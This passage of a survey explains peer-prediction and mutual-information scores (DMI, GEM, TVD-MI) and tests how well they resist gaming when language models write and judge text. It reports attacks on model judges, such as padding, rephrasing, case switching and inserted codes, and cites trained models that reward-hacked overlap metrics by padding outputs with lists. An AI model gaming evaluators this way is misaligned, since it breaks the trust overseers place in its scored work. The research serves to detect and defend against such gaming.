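### Manipulations that use more than the reviewer's signal

The proof averages ratios with weights that don't depend on the other reviewer's report. This is valid only if the distortion uses no information about that report beyond the reviewer's own signal. Suppose both reviewers agree, without reading the papers, to say "good" about those with odd submission numbers and "bad" about the rest. Their verdicts always match, each of the four gaps grows to 0.25, and the score rises from 0.30 to 0.50.

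Reviewers may do this without planning to, because both might judge papers by something quick to check, such as spelling. Peer-grading schemes have to deal with this temptation. The data processing inequality doesn't limit the score in either case, just as it doesn't for the writer in the first section who crams in detail from the source.

### When losing information means worse work

An editor who knows how a reviewer turns signals into reports can never decide better with a garbled report than with the signal itself, because an editor with the signal could garble it in the same way. But for the score to be tied to performance, it must fall whenever the editor's decisions get worse.

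This happens in a simple model of the two reviewers. Suppose half of the papers are good, and each reviewer judges 89% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. The reviewers then agree 80% of the time, as in the example. An editor who follows the first reviewer's honest verdicts is right 89% of the time. If that reviewer instead reports half of the papers she judges bad as good, the editor is right 69% of the time, and the reviewer's total-variation score is halved.

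The model can also allow more than two grades. If papers are either good or bad and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, two signals that imply different chances that a paper is good also imply different chances that an honest, informative colleague will like it. Mixing up such signals destroys information about both the paper and the colleague's verdict, so the score must fall if $f$ is strictly convex. Under these assumptions, the score is both gaming-proof and tied to performance against every garbling, provided the editor interprets the reports correctly.

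The score stops tracking a review's value to the editor when the editor needs something that the other reviewer's report doesn't reflect. Suppose one reviewer checks each paper's statistics and her colleague never does. If statistical errors are unrelated to anything he notices, she can leave them out of her reviews and keep her full score, whichever $f$ the evaluator uses. The editor may then publish papers with broken analyses. Conversely, two reviewers who follow the same mistaken fashion can agree 80% of the time about papers whose real quality neither can detect. Distorting their verdicts then lowers the score without making the editor's decisions any worse.

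A more informative report may also not be more useful. A short review that leaves out minor details shares less information with other reviews, but a busy editor may find it more helpful. Even an uninformative report can beat an honest one if the reader takes it literally. Suppose nine papers in ten are good and a reviewer judges each correctly 80% of the time. An editor who follows her honest verdicts is right on 80% of the papers. The editor would be right on 90% if she always said "good", even though her reports would then have zero mutual information with anyone else's.

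Robertson and Koyejo have weakened their own claims. In the abstract of their first version, from 2025, they claimed that attempts to game a metric degrade task performance as well as information, and that f-mutual information measures are the unique gaming-resistant mechanisms under certain conditions. The uniqueness claim depends on those conditions, since Bregman mutual information also prevents a reviewer from gaining by garbling. In the 2026 version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they state that the link between gaming and quality does not always hold. They describe their score as a measure of information shared with peers, not of correctness, and advise against using it alone as a ranking.

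## How much data does the guarantee need, and what survives estimation error?

The proof that garbling can't raise a mutual-information score applies to the true probabilities, but an evaluator has only a sample of reports, and applying the formula to the observed frequencies can reward gaming. Suppose two reviewers each like 90% of papers, and both dislike the same paper 2% of the time, compared with 1% if their verdicts were unrelated. Honest reports then have a true total-variation score of 0.02. If the evaluator has only two papers, the observed frequencies give a score of 0.5 when each reviewer likes exactly one of them, and zero otherwise. Honest reviewers produce this pattern 4.6% of the time, for an average score of 0.023. If one reviewer tosses a coin instead of reading, her reports carry no information about the papers, but the pattern appears 9% of the time and the average score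 nearly doubles to 0.045.

### Scores that are right on average

The guarantee would carry over to small samples if the evaluator had an *unbiased* estimate, a payment whose average equals the true score for every possible set of probabilities. Neither Shannon's mutual information nor the total-variation score has such an estimate from any fixed number of papers. With four papers, for example, the chance of seeing a particular sequence of verdict pairs is a product of four probabilities. The average payment is a weighted sum of these products, so it is a polynomial of degree at most four. Shannon's measure contains logarithms and the total-variation score contains absolute values, so neither is a polynomial of any degree.

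*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* gets round this with *determinant mutual information*, which takes the determinant of the table of probabilities. In the example of the two reviewers who agree 80% of the time, the determinant is

$$0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15.$$

The determinant is zero when the verdicts are unrelated. If a reviewer says "good" about a share $a$ of the papers she likes and a share $b$ of those she dislikes, she multiplies the determinant by $a - b$, which always lies between −1 and 1. If she says "good" about every paper she likes and half of those she dislikes, $a - b$ is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the determinant falls from 0.15 to 0.075. Always saying "good" makes it zero, and reversing every verdict changes only its sign.

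The evaluator pays for the square of the determinant, which takes four papers to estimate:

1. Divide the papers into two pairs.
2. Give a pair +1 if both reviewers like the same paper and dislike the other, −1 if each likes the one that the other dislikes, and 0 if either reviewer gives both papers the same verdict.
3. Multiply the results for the two pairs.

Each pair averages twice the determinant, or 0.30. Because the pairs are independent, their product averages 0.09, which is four times the squared determinant. The distortion cuts this average by three quarters, to 0.0225. A single pair would need only two papers, but it has the same weakness as the scheme of Dasgupta and Ghosh in the previous section. If one reviewer reverses every verdict, the other's honest reports get a negative score. Squaring removes the sign and makes honest reporting the best strategy against any peer who applies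 one rule to every paper.

The average payment of 0.09 is a poor guide to any single payment, because honest reviewers receive zero about 88% of the time. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) derives the least variable estimate by averaging over every ordering of the papers. On the same scale, this estimate pays two thirds of a point if the reviewers both like two papers and both dislike the other two, or if each reviewer likes exactly the two papers the other dislikes. It deducts a third of a point if each of the four combinations of verdicts appears once. In the example, the averaging lowers the variance of the payment by about 40%.

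### The smallest possible number of papers

Aznag and colleagues proved that at least four papers are needed to estimate a measure without bias if garbling never raises it and unrelated reports score zero, unless the measure is always zero. With two possible verdicts, a polynomial that is zero whenever the verdicts are unrelated must contain the determinant as a factor. If it contained only one such factor, the score would change sign as the determinant passed through zero, but the two requirements rule out negative scores. The polynomial must therefore contain the squared determinant, which has degree four and so needs at least four papers to estimate without bias.

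With four or five papers, the only such measures are the squared determinant and rescaled versions of it. Other measures become possible with six papers, including one that gives a higher score when a reviewer uses one verdict more often than the other.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the minimum to questions with $n$ possible answers, which need at least $2n$ tasks. A five-point scale therefore needs at least ten papers. With ten papers, the payment in the original determinant scheme is zero unless both reviewers use all five grades within each group of five papers. Even if the reviewers always agree and all grades are equally common, this happens in only about one in 680 batches.

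A more serious limitation affects every fixed-sample measure of this kind when there are three or more grades. Suppose two reviewers use "accept", "borderline" and "reject" equally often, and when one chooses "borderline", the other's grades are distributed as if the first had tossed a coin between "accept" and "reject". The reviewers can still agree on "accept" and "reject" more often than chance, but the determinant is zero. Kong proved that every such measure must be zero whenever one grade is equivalent to a random mixture of the others. Honest reviewers then score zero, the same as reviewers who ignore the papers, so the score is still gaming-proof but isn't tied to performance.

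If one reviewer gives one to five stars and the other only a thumbs up or down, the first reviewer's average payment is zero whatever she does. Asking both reviewers for a thumbs up or down would restore the payment, but Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, notes that the determinant scheme is generally not truthful when reviewers have to compress finely graded impressions into a few answers.

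### Relaxing the requirements

An evaluator can avoid these limits by protecting against fewer manipulations. Kong describes a scheme that needs only four papers for any number of grades, even if the reviewers use different scales. Its expected payment is the sum of the squared differences between the probability of each pair of verdicts and what that probability would be if the verdicts were unrelated. No reviewer can gain by relabelling grades, ignoring the papers, or choosing at random between these two strategies, but a reviewer can gain by merging grades. In Kong's example, a reviewer has three grades, two of which imply the same probabilities for her colleague's verdict. Using one grade for both raises her expected payment from 1/12 to 1/9. She would still gain if the two grades differed slightly, even though merging them would then lose information.

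Another way is to let the number of papers vary. Aznag and colleagues use one of the measures built from scoring rules, the improvement in a Brier forecast of the second reviewer's verdict. No fixed number of papers gives an unbiased estimate of this improvement, but a stopping rule does. The evaluator starts with two papers, and each gets a pair of verdicts, one from each reviewer. If the two pairs differ, the process stops, and the first reviewer loses a point if the second gave both papers the same verdict. If the pairs are identical, the evaluator sends more papers until the first reviewer repeats her original verdict, and she scores the number of extra papers minus one.

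In the two-reviewer example, this takes 2.68 papers on average, and the average never exceeds three with any number of grades. Honest reports earn 0.18 and the distorted ones 0.06. Unlike the determinant, this score falls whenever garbling changes what a report implies about the other reviewer's verdict. But a reviewer who knows the stopping rule can exploit it by avoiding her first verdict for as long as she likes once the extra papers start arriving, because each paper adds a point. A slower version, which takes three papers on average when there are two verdicts, removes this incentive because its payment doesn't depend on how many papers she reads.

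The stopping rule shows how much these proofs rely on reviewers treating each paper separately. Real reviewers often receive a whole batch and may adjust their verdicts to avoid rejecting everything. Frongillo proved that under the determinant scheme, honesty remains a best response even for someone who sees all the papers before reporting, provided each of the other reviewers applies the same rule to every paper. If the other reviewer always reports "good, bad, good, bad", an honest reviewer averages zero, while one who copies the pattern scores one point every time. Two honest reviewers who always agree, and like half of the papers, average only a quarter of a point. Sending the papers to each reviewer in a different random order would keep reviewers from matching each other through this pattern, but not through one based on something visible in the papers.

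### What a sample of text can certify

Reviews in prose have so many possible wordings that a table of probabilities is useless. Robertson and Koyejo ask how high a score an evaluator could safely certify without knowing anything about the distribution of texts. Their evaluator has $N$ pairs of reports, looks only at which reports recur, and wants a lower limit on the true score that holds with confidence $1-\delta$. They prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta - 1/k$, this lower limit is no higher than

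$$\frac{f(M)}{M} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\Big) f(0), \qquad M = 2kN^2.$$

The function $f$ defines the mutual information, and $k$ is any whole number. With 100 pairs and $k = 10$, $M$ is 200,000. The ceiling is then 0.999995 for the total-variation score, which can't exceed 1. For Shannon's measure, it is $\ln 200{,}000$, or about 12.2 nats. Doubling the Shannon ceiling to 24.4 nats would take about 45,000 pairs.

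The ceiling comes from the birthday problem. Suppose there are 200,000 equally likely papers, and each always gets the same review, which no other paper gets. Two reviews of the same paper then share 12.2 nats of information. A sample of 100 papers will probably contain no repeats, so it will look just like a sample from a trillion papers, where the two reviews would share 27.6 nats. An evaluator who certified more than 12.2 nats after seeing no repeats would usually be wrong if there were only 200,000 papers.

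A high ceiling doesn't guarantee that some method can reach it. An evaluator who looks only at repeats can't distinguish perfectly matched reviews from unrelated ones, since 100 unrelated reviews from a large enough pool would also all be different. The 0.999995 ceiling therefore shows only that this argument places almost no limit on the total-variation score. The Shannon ceiling doesn't matter for yes-or-no verdicts, because they can share at most 0.69 nats. Robertson and Koyejo describe the result as a worst case that doesn't predict how scores will behave on real text.

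Real evaluators can read the reviews as well as count repeats. Robertson and Koyejo's same-paper score is the share of real pairs that the judging model, the *critic*, accepts minus the share of mismatched pairs it accepts. For any critic chosen in advance, the expected difference can't exceed the true total-variation score, and the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. These properties are a more practical reason to prefer total variation than the ceiling, but the estimate can still be far too low if the critic misses what the reviews have in common.

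### When the estimate is slightly wrong

More data removes sampling error but not a critic's systematic mistakes. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, show how much of the guarantee survives such mistakes. Let $I(h)$ and $I(m)$ be the true mutual information for honest work and for a manipulation $m$, and let $S(h)$ and $S(m)$ be the expected scores the evaluator actually gives. If the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, for honest work or for any manipulation in the class, then

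$$S(m) \le I(m) + \varepsilon \le I(h) + \varepsilon \le S(h) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The middle step is the data processing inequality. Gaming can therefore raise the expected score by at most $2\varepsilon$, and a manipulation that lowers the true information by more than $2\varepsilon$ still lowers the score.

In the two-reviewer example, reporting half of the bad papers as good lowers the true total-variation score from 0.30 to 0.15. If each estimated score is off by at most 0.05, honest reporting still scores at least 0.25 and the distortion at most 0.20. If the estimates can be off by 0.10, the distortion could score 0.25 and honest reporting only 0.20. Small lies are harder to deter. Reporting one bad paper in ten as good lowers the true score by only 0.03, so honest reporting is certain to score higher only if the error is below 0.015.

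The bound depends on the largest error over all manipulations, while tests of a critic usually measure its average error on a sample of ordinary reports. The difference matters because optimisation searches for the report with the highest score, and that score may be high because of an error in the gamer's favour. Suppose the critic's errors were independent across manipulations and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A typical error would be harmless in the example, but the largest error in the gamer's favour among 10,000 manipulations would be nearly 0.08. Training can also push a writer toward texts unlike any on which the evaluator tested the critic. Xu and colleagues warn that $\varepsilon$ may be large for such texts and call the uniform condition strong.

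The critic score of Robertson and Koyejo needs less. On average, a fixed critic's score can't exceed the true total-variation score, even for manipulated reports, so $S(m) \le I(m) \le I(h)$ under garbling. Garbling can therefore gain at most $I(h) - S(h)$, the amount by which the critic underestimates honest reports. If the critic gives honest reviews 0.7 and their true score is 0.95, garbling can raise the score by at most 0.25. The evaluator needs the critic to be accurate only on honest reports, which are easier to collect than every possible manipulation.

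### Rewards that aren't proportional to the score

Even an exact guarantee about the average score may not deter the reviewer in the first section who needed 8 points for a bonus. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* finds that no existing peer prediction scheme makes honesty the best way to reach every threshold without strong assumptions about how reviewers' signals are related.

The Peer Truth Serum is one scheme that fails. It rewards agreement in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. If 10% of papers are flawed, agreeing on "flawed" earns 10 points and agreeing on "sound" earns 1.1. Suppose two honest reviewers agree on "flawed" for 6% of papers and on "sound" for 86%. Honesty then earns 1.56 points on average, while always saying "flawed" earns 1. But always saying "flawed" raises the chance of earning 10 points from 6% to 10%, so a reviewer who is rewarded only for a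 top score would always say "flawed".

As in forecasting contests, a lottery solves the problem. It works here for any truthful scheme whose scores have upper and lower limits. The evaluator rescales the score to lie between 0 and 1 and uses it as the chance of winning a fixed prize. The drawback is again extra noise. With the four-paper determinant payment, an honest reviewer in the running example would win 54.5% of the time, and one who ignored the papers would win 50% of the time. The evaluator can recover some of the lost precision by splitting the papers into several groups, holding a separate lottery for each, and averaging the results.

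*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* also proposes a less noisy scheme for yes-or-no verdicts, called *enforced agreement*. It rewards agreement but fixes in advance how many times each verdict may count. If the quota is five "good" verdicts in ten and a reviewer calls all ten papers good, the evaluator flips five of her verdicts at random before comparing them with the other reviewer's. She gains nothing by favouring the more common verdict. If verdicts are positively correlated and the other reviewer is honest, honesty gives her the best chance of reaching any given threshold. With three or more possible answers, the scheme still rewards honesty on average but loses this stronger property.

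## Do these scores resist gaming when language models write and judge the text?

An evaluator can't score written reviews by counting pairs of verdicts, but a language model can estimate how much the reviews share, because it learned in training which texts tend to go together. The estimate's accuracy depends on the model, and tricks that raise a model judge's ratings might also raise the estimate.

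### Scoring a review by how well it predicts another

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses these probabilities to extend the scheme of Miller and colleagues to prose. To score Alice's review of a paper, its Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) puts the review in a prompt, tells the model that it is the second reviewer, and records the probability the model gives to each successive token of the review that Bob actually wrote. Alice's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so her score is higher when her review helps the model predict Bob's.

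Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, subtract the log probability that the model gives to Bob's review $y$ when it hasn't seen Alice's review $x$:

$$\text{GEM}(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y).$$

GEM stands for Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. If the model's probabilities are right, the average score over many papers equals Shannon's mutual information. The subtracted term doesn't affect Alice's incentives because she can't change it, but without it she would lose points whenever Bob wrote at length.

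Suppose Bob points out a gap in the main proof. If the model gave that remark a probability of 1 in 1,000 before seeing Alice's review and 1 in 10 afterwards, Alice scores $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. If Bob also calls the paper clearly written, and her review raises the probability of that remark from 1 in 5 to 1 in 4, she scores only 0.2 nats for it.

One review can also help predict another because they share a style or both repeat the abstract. Both methods therefore usually have a language model rewrite the reviews as plain summaries first. The evaluator can also add the abstract to both prompts, so that repeating it adds little to the score. Xu and colleagues compared GEM scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.30 for the raw reviews, 0.43 for the summaries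 and 0.48 with the abstract added.

Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities. For these, Lu and colleagues split Bob's review into separate judgments and ask the model to rate, from −3 to 3, how strongly Alice's review supports each one. *PromptNCE* (2026) also uses only prompts to estimate how much information two texts share, and it tests the estimates against values derived from human data.

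### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo's same-paper score, TVD-MI (named after total variation distance), requires only a category from the model. The prompt contains two responses and instructions to judge whether they seem to come from the same source, looking for shared details that would be unlikely otherwise. A category is enough because the best critic for the total-variation score depends only on whether a pair is more typical of real pairs than of mismatched ones. GEM also requires an estimate of how much more typical the pair is.

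If the critic accepts 90% of real pairs and 5% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.85. Suppose every reviewer then adds the same stock phrases. Real pairs look no more alike than before, but mismatched pairs might. If the critic still accepts 90% of real pairs but now accepts 10% of mismatched ones, the score falls to 0.80. A judge that rates each review separately can't use this comparison to detect the filler.

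The weakness of the comparison is that unrelated papers are easy to tell apart. A review can get a paper's results wrong and still obviously be about that paper. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) makes this point about image captions. When the mismatched examples come from unrelated images, the ideal score measures how strongly a caption is associated with an image, not whether the caption is correct. In a simplified example, that score can't separate a true caption from a false one on the same topic. Training the scorer on edited copies of the captions lets it tell the two apart again.

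The original design can also require many comparisons, because their number grows with the square of the number of systems (*Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, 2025). With 30 writers, the critic makes 870 comparisons for each source text.

### Padding and rephrasing

Xu and colleagues tested GEM on 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2023, each with three human reviews. They scored one review against the other two, altered it, and scored it again. For comparison, GPT-4o judged the same reviews on understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. The padding was a set of fixed, meaningless sentences added to each section of every review. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations.

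| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Let GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Let Llama 3.1 rephrase it | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete every other sentence, let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace it with a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |

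Padding and rephrasing raised the judge's scores only slightly, but they take almost no effort. The last row is more worrying, because a reviewer who had a language model invent a review from the abstract would have gained 0.72 standard deviations from the judge and lost points under GEM. However, removing half of the sentences changed the judge's scores about three times as much as GEM's.

Part of GEM's resistance may come from the rewriting step, since a summary is likely to leave out meaningless sentences before GEM scores it. A judge that read the same summaries might ignore the padding too. Meaningless text also raised human ratings of reviews in an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues cite.

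### Thirty ways to write the same text

Robertson and Koyejo tested a wider range of dishonest writing. They used ten collections of texts: two for translation, seven for summarisation and one for peer review. For each collection, they had GPT-4o-mini follow about 30 instructions. Some called for accurate work, and others for accurate content in an unusual style, such as poetry or bureaucratic prose. The "problematic" instructions called for distortions, such as changed facts or hints of a conspiracy, or for minimal effort, such as three bullet points of at most five words each.

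They measured how many standard deviations the average score of the good-faith texts was above that of the problematic texts, and set 0.5 as the pass mark. TVD-MI, GPPM and a third measure, which like GEM uses token probabilities, all passed in ten of ten collections. A model judge given the source passed in nine, and one without it passed in four. In three collections, the judge without the source scored the problematic texts higher on average, by 1.69 standard deviations for peer reviews.

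GPT-4o-mini served as both the judge and the TVD-MI critic. The blind judge and the critic also both compared responses in pairs, so much of the difference between them seems to come from the question the model was asked. But a judge that can see the source may do better than TVD-MI. On summaries of medical papers, the gap was 8.1 standard deviations for this judge and 6.5 for TVD-MI. With Llama 3.3 70B in both roles on a smaller sample, the gaps were 9.7 and 6.7.

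These gaps are large because they average over many comparisons. A stricter test compares two pairs of texts from the same source, one with two faithful texts and the other with a faithful and a problematic text, and measures how often the faithful pair scores higher. This frequency is the *AUC* (area under the curve), and guessing would give 0.5. TVD-MI scored 0.70 to 0.77 on translations and summaries, and it scored higher than the judge with access to the source in nine of the ten collections. Robertson and Koyejo added this test after registering their plan, so its results are weaker evidence than those of a test planned in advance.

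On peer reviews, TVD-MI's AUC was only 0.544. A paper is about 20 times as long as its review, so two honest reviewers can easily pick out different points. Faithful machine-written reviews scored 0.901 on average and low-effort ones 0.894, so a reviewer paid by this score would have gained almost nothing by reading carefully. Reviews written for the conference by human experts averaged only 0.818. This may be because almost all the other reviews in the comparison came from GPT-4o-mini, and a human who noticed different things shared less with them.

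A similar problem appears in the news summaries. Summaries with altered facts scored 0.371 on TVD-MI, well below the 0.702 for faithful ones. But summaries that hinted at a conspiracy scored 0.623, close to the 0.636 for the human-written reference summaries. Altering a fact removes a detail that other summaries share, while adding an invented conspiracy can leave the shared details in place.

### Four attacks on the surface of the text

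Robertson and Koyejo also attacked the scores themselves, using summaries of Reddit posts. They switched the case of every fifth character, added formatting tags, appended a string of X's, or inserted short codes at regular intervals.

| Attack | TVD-MI AUC | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched case | 0.707 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| Formatting tags | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
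| String of X's | 0.759 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Inserted codes | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

Without an attack, TVD-MI had an AUC of 0.772 and the judge given the source had an AUC of 0.655. Under attack, TVD-MI kept most of its ability to separate faithful from problematic summaries, while inserted codes brought the judge close to guessing.

A score can keep the texts in the right order and still be gamed. TVD-MI's average score rose under every attack, by between 0.03 and 0.11, while both judges' scores fell on average. Switching the case of letters adds no information about a Reddit post, so it can't have raised the true total-variation score. The 0.07 increase under that attack must come from the critic's estimation error, which the previous section described. The inserted codes, however, may have raised the true score, because the researchers derived them from the context. If two summaries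 of the same post carry the same code, the code is shared information, like the submission numbers that let two lazy reviewers coordinate.

### Agreement with people and resistance to gaming

In their 2026 comparison, Xu and colleagues put these methods through the same tests on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They also introduced a new measure, which keeps the total-variation score but breaks each reference text into single claims. A model then says whether the candidate text supports each claim. The score is

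$$\text{share of the matching reference's claims supported} \;-\; \text{average share for unrelated references}.$$

A review that supports 7 of 10 claims from a colleague's review of the same paper, and 1 in 10 from reviews of other papers, scores 0.6. As with the whole-text critic, the expected score can't exceed the true total-variation information. Asking about single claims should make the measure more sensitive, because a review that has lost half its content is still recognisably about the same paper but supports fewer of the colleague's points.

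The *degradation* tests removed or corrupted information, for example by deleting sentences, reversing the verdict or cutting the text to about a tenth of its length. A measure failed if its average score didn't fall significantly. The *manipulation* tests added filler, rephrased the text, or rewrote it to sound more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme. A measure failed these if its average score rose significantly. Not every test suited every dataset, which left 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests. The first four numeric columns below give rank correlations with human ratings.

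| Scorer | Student reviews, first set | Student reviews, second set | Summaries | Medical answers | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini judge | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 judge | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |
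| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI, whole text | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI, single claims | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |

The language-model judges agree best with human ratings and are the easiest to game. Rewriting reviews to sound more favourable raised GPT-4o-mini's scores by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. All four judges gave long answers to questions higher scores when a rewrite hedged every claim, and also when it overstated every claim. Since opposite changes had the same effect, the judges were probably responding more to the fluent rewriting than to how confidently the claims were stated.

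Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge but none when it served as the critic for both versions of TVD-MI. As in Robertson and Koyejo's study, changing the question made more difference than changing the model would have.

A measure can correlate well with human ratings and still do badly on tests of manipulation because the two tests use different texts. The correlation is measured on ordinary texts, where polish and length often accompany good work, much as long essays tended to earn high marks in the first section. A judge that relies on these features will often agree with people. Manipulation changes the features without improving the content, so agreement on ordinary texts doesn't protect against it. Developers who choose an evaluator by its correlation with human ratings may therefore choose one that is easy to game.

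Not every increase in a judge's score was clearly a mistake. Rephrasing can make a review easier to read, which an editor might value. One of the degradation tests replaced each text with one that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from limited context, such as an abstract or only the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the replacement medical answers 1.2 standard deviations higher than the originals. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure, but a capable model may well answer a medical question better from its own knowledge than the original text did.

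### How much the clean record proves

A score that gave every text the same mark would pass all 30 manipulation tests. The whole-text version of TVD-MI is partly like this, since it failed to fall in 15 of the 37 degradation tests, including those that reversed the verdict in two of the three sets of reviews. Cutting medical answers to about a tenth of their length raised its score by 0.34 standard deviations. The study labels this change a degradation, so it doesn't count among the 30 manipulations, but a writer could use it to game the score.

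Random variation in a score also makes the manipulation tests easier to pass. GEM failed two of them, one because filler raised its score by 0.06 standard deviations and the other because rephrasing raised it by 0.07. For the whole-text TVD-MI, the margins of error in those tests were about 0.14 and 0.13, so increases of the same size would not have counted as significant.

The single-claim version has a more convincing record. It detected 34 of the 37 degradations, and its margins of error were typically about half as wide. The three it missed were all texts written from limited context, which may not have been worse than the originals. Its agreement with human ratings was weak, at about 0.2 on three of the four datasets, so a score can reliably penalize distortion but still be poor at predicting which of two honest texts people will prefer.

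GEM's resistance to rephrasing depended on the exact prompt. It resisted rephrasing in the original study, where the prompt mainly asked for better language. The 2026 prompt also let the model reorganise the review, and GEM's score rose slightly on a new set of ICLR papers. The judges' scores rose more, by 0.25 standard deviations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.17 for GPT-5-mini. But a small change to one prompt was enough to make GEM fail a test it had passed, and someone who wants a higher score can try many prompts.

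### Adding every detail that a peer might mention

Cramming in detail from the source, as the writer in the first section does, is a harder problem because the data processing inequality doesn't cover it. If Alice doesn't know which flaws Bob will mention, she can list all of them, along with every dataset, theorem and limitation in the paper.

The single-claim measure looks especially easy to game, because its formula checks only the claims in the reference. Suppose the reference is Bob's review, which contains ten claims. A focused review that supports four of them, and nothing in reviews of other papers, scores 0.4. An exhaustive list that supports eight of them scores 0.8, no matter how many useless points it also contains. Such lists have less to gain under the whole-text TVD-MI, since faithful reviews already score close to the maximum of 1. But a reviewer who misrepresents the method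 might recover some of the lost score by adding accurate details from elsewhere in the paper.

Systems trained on other overlap-based rewards have behaved similarly. In *CoRe* (2026), a model that rewrote search queries learned to append clauses covering several things the user might have meant, which raised its measured relevance. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that named people's emotions produced long lists of emotion words, because each extra word was another chance of a match. Both teams added length penalties. A length limit would also restrain Alice, but she could still fill the space with whatever Bob is most likely to mention, whether or not it helps the editor.

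GEM may already reward this kind of coverage when nobody is trying to game it. Xu and colleagues had various language models review the ICLR papers, and several large models scored higher than the human reviewers. The researchers suspect that the models restated strengths and weaknesses the papers' authors had already acknowledged, while the humans did not. When the researchers added a summary of those points to both prompts, so that repeating them earned little, the human reviewers scored highest.

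This remedy would fail if the evaluator put the whole paper in both prompts and the model understood it perfectly. The theory behind GEM assumes that two reviews are related only through the paper they discuss, so Alice's review would not help the model predict Bob's, and every review would score zero. The evaluator therefore has to decide which details are so easy to copy that they deserve no credit. As language models make more of a paper easy to extract, fewer details remain that can distinguish a careful reviewer.

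Robertson and Koyejo say they did not test attacks that maximise overlap. Xu and colleagues likewise fixed their manipulations in advance, and they call for tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score. No such test of GEM or TVD-MI appears to have been published by December 2026. The existing attacks do cover what a model would most likely try first, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes exploiting style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. But if padding doesn't raise the score, an optimiser will go on to try other changes. Training a model on peer-prediction scores, as *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes, gives it many more chances to find a weakness than a fixed list of six manipulations does.

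## Can peer graders be kept from gaming by careless or biased grading?

In large courses, students often mark each other's essays, and the course staff turn those marks into grades. The staff may also give students points for grading well. A student can game this by marking essays without reading them properly, or by marking down rivals to get a better place in the class. De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, report that students in real classrooms gave every submission the top grade, which means everyone gets the top grade if the course averages the marks.

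### When every grader takes the same shortcut

Peer prediction rewards a grader for how her marks relate to her classmates' marks. If her classmates' marks have nothing to do with the quality of the essays, she gains nothing by judging quality herself. Economists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*. The simplest example is a class in which everybody gives full marks. Rewards based on mutual information give graders nothing for this, because constant marks share no information. But graders can still earn those rewards if they all base their marks on something that varies between essays and takes no effort to see, such as length.

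Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that no scheme can rule out this problem if it relies on reports alone and has to work without advance knowledge of how graders' impressions are distributed. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any such scheme and a pattern of impressions for which it makes honesty an equilibrium. For example, each grader finds half of the essays good, and two graders agree 80% of the time.
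2. Imagine a class whose judgments of quality follow this pattern, and whose quick impressions of length happen to follow it too. Length has nothing to do with quality in this class.
3. If everyone reports length, the scheme receives the same mix of reports as if everyone had reported quality. It therefore pays the same on average, and reporting length is an equilibrium as well.
4. Judging quality takes effort, and glancing at the length doesn't. Every grader is better off when they all report length.

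The theorem shows only that each scheme fails in some class. In the example, honest grading is still an equilibrium, and it would earn the most if careful readers agreed with each other much more than graders who glance at length. In practice the opposite is more likely, since length is easier to agree on than quality. Under the scheme of Dasgupta and Ghosh, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, graders who all sort the essays into a long half and a short half earn 0.50 points, compared with 0.30 for honest graders who agree about quality 80% of the time. With five grades instead of two, graders earn 0.80 by following a cue that they all read the same way and that divides the essays evenly among the grades.

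### Comparing some marks with the teacher's

A teacher or teaching assistant can usually grade a few of the essays too. A *spot check* compares a randomly chosen peer grade with the trusted mark that the teacher or assistant gave the same essay. In the simplest scheme that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown consider, a grader earns points for matching the trusted mark if checked, and a flat reward $W$ otherwise.

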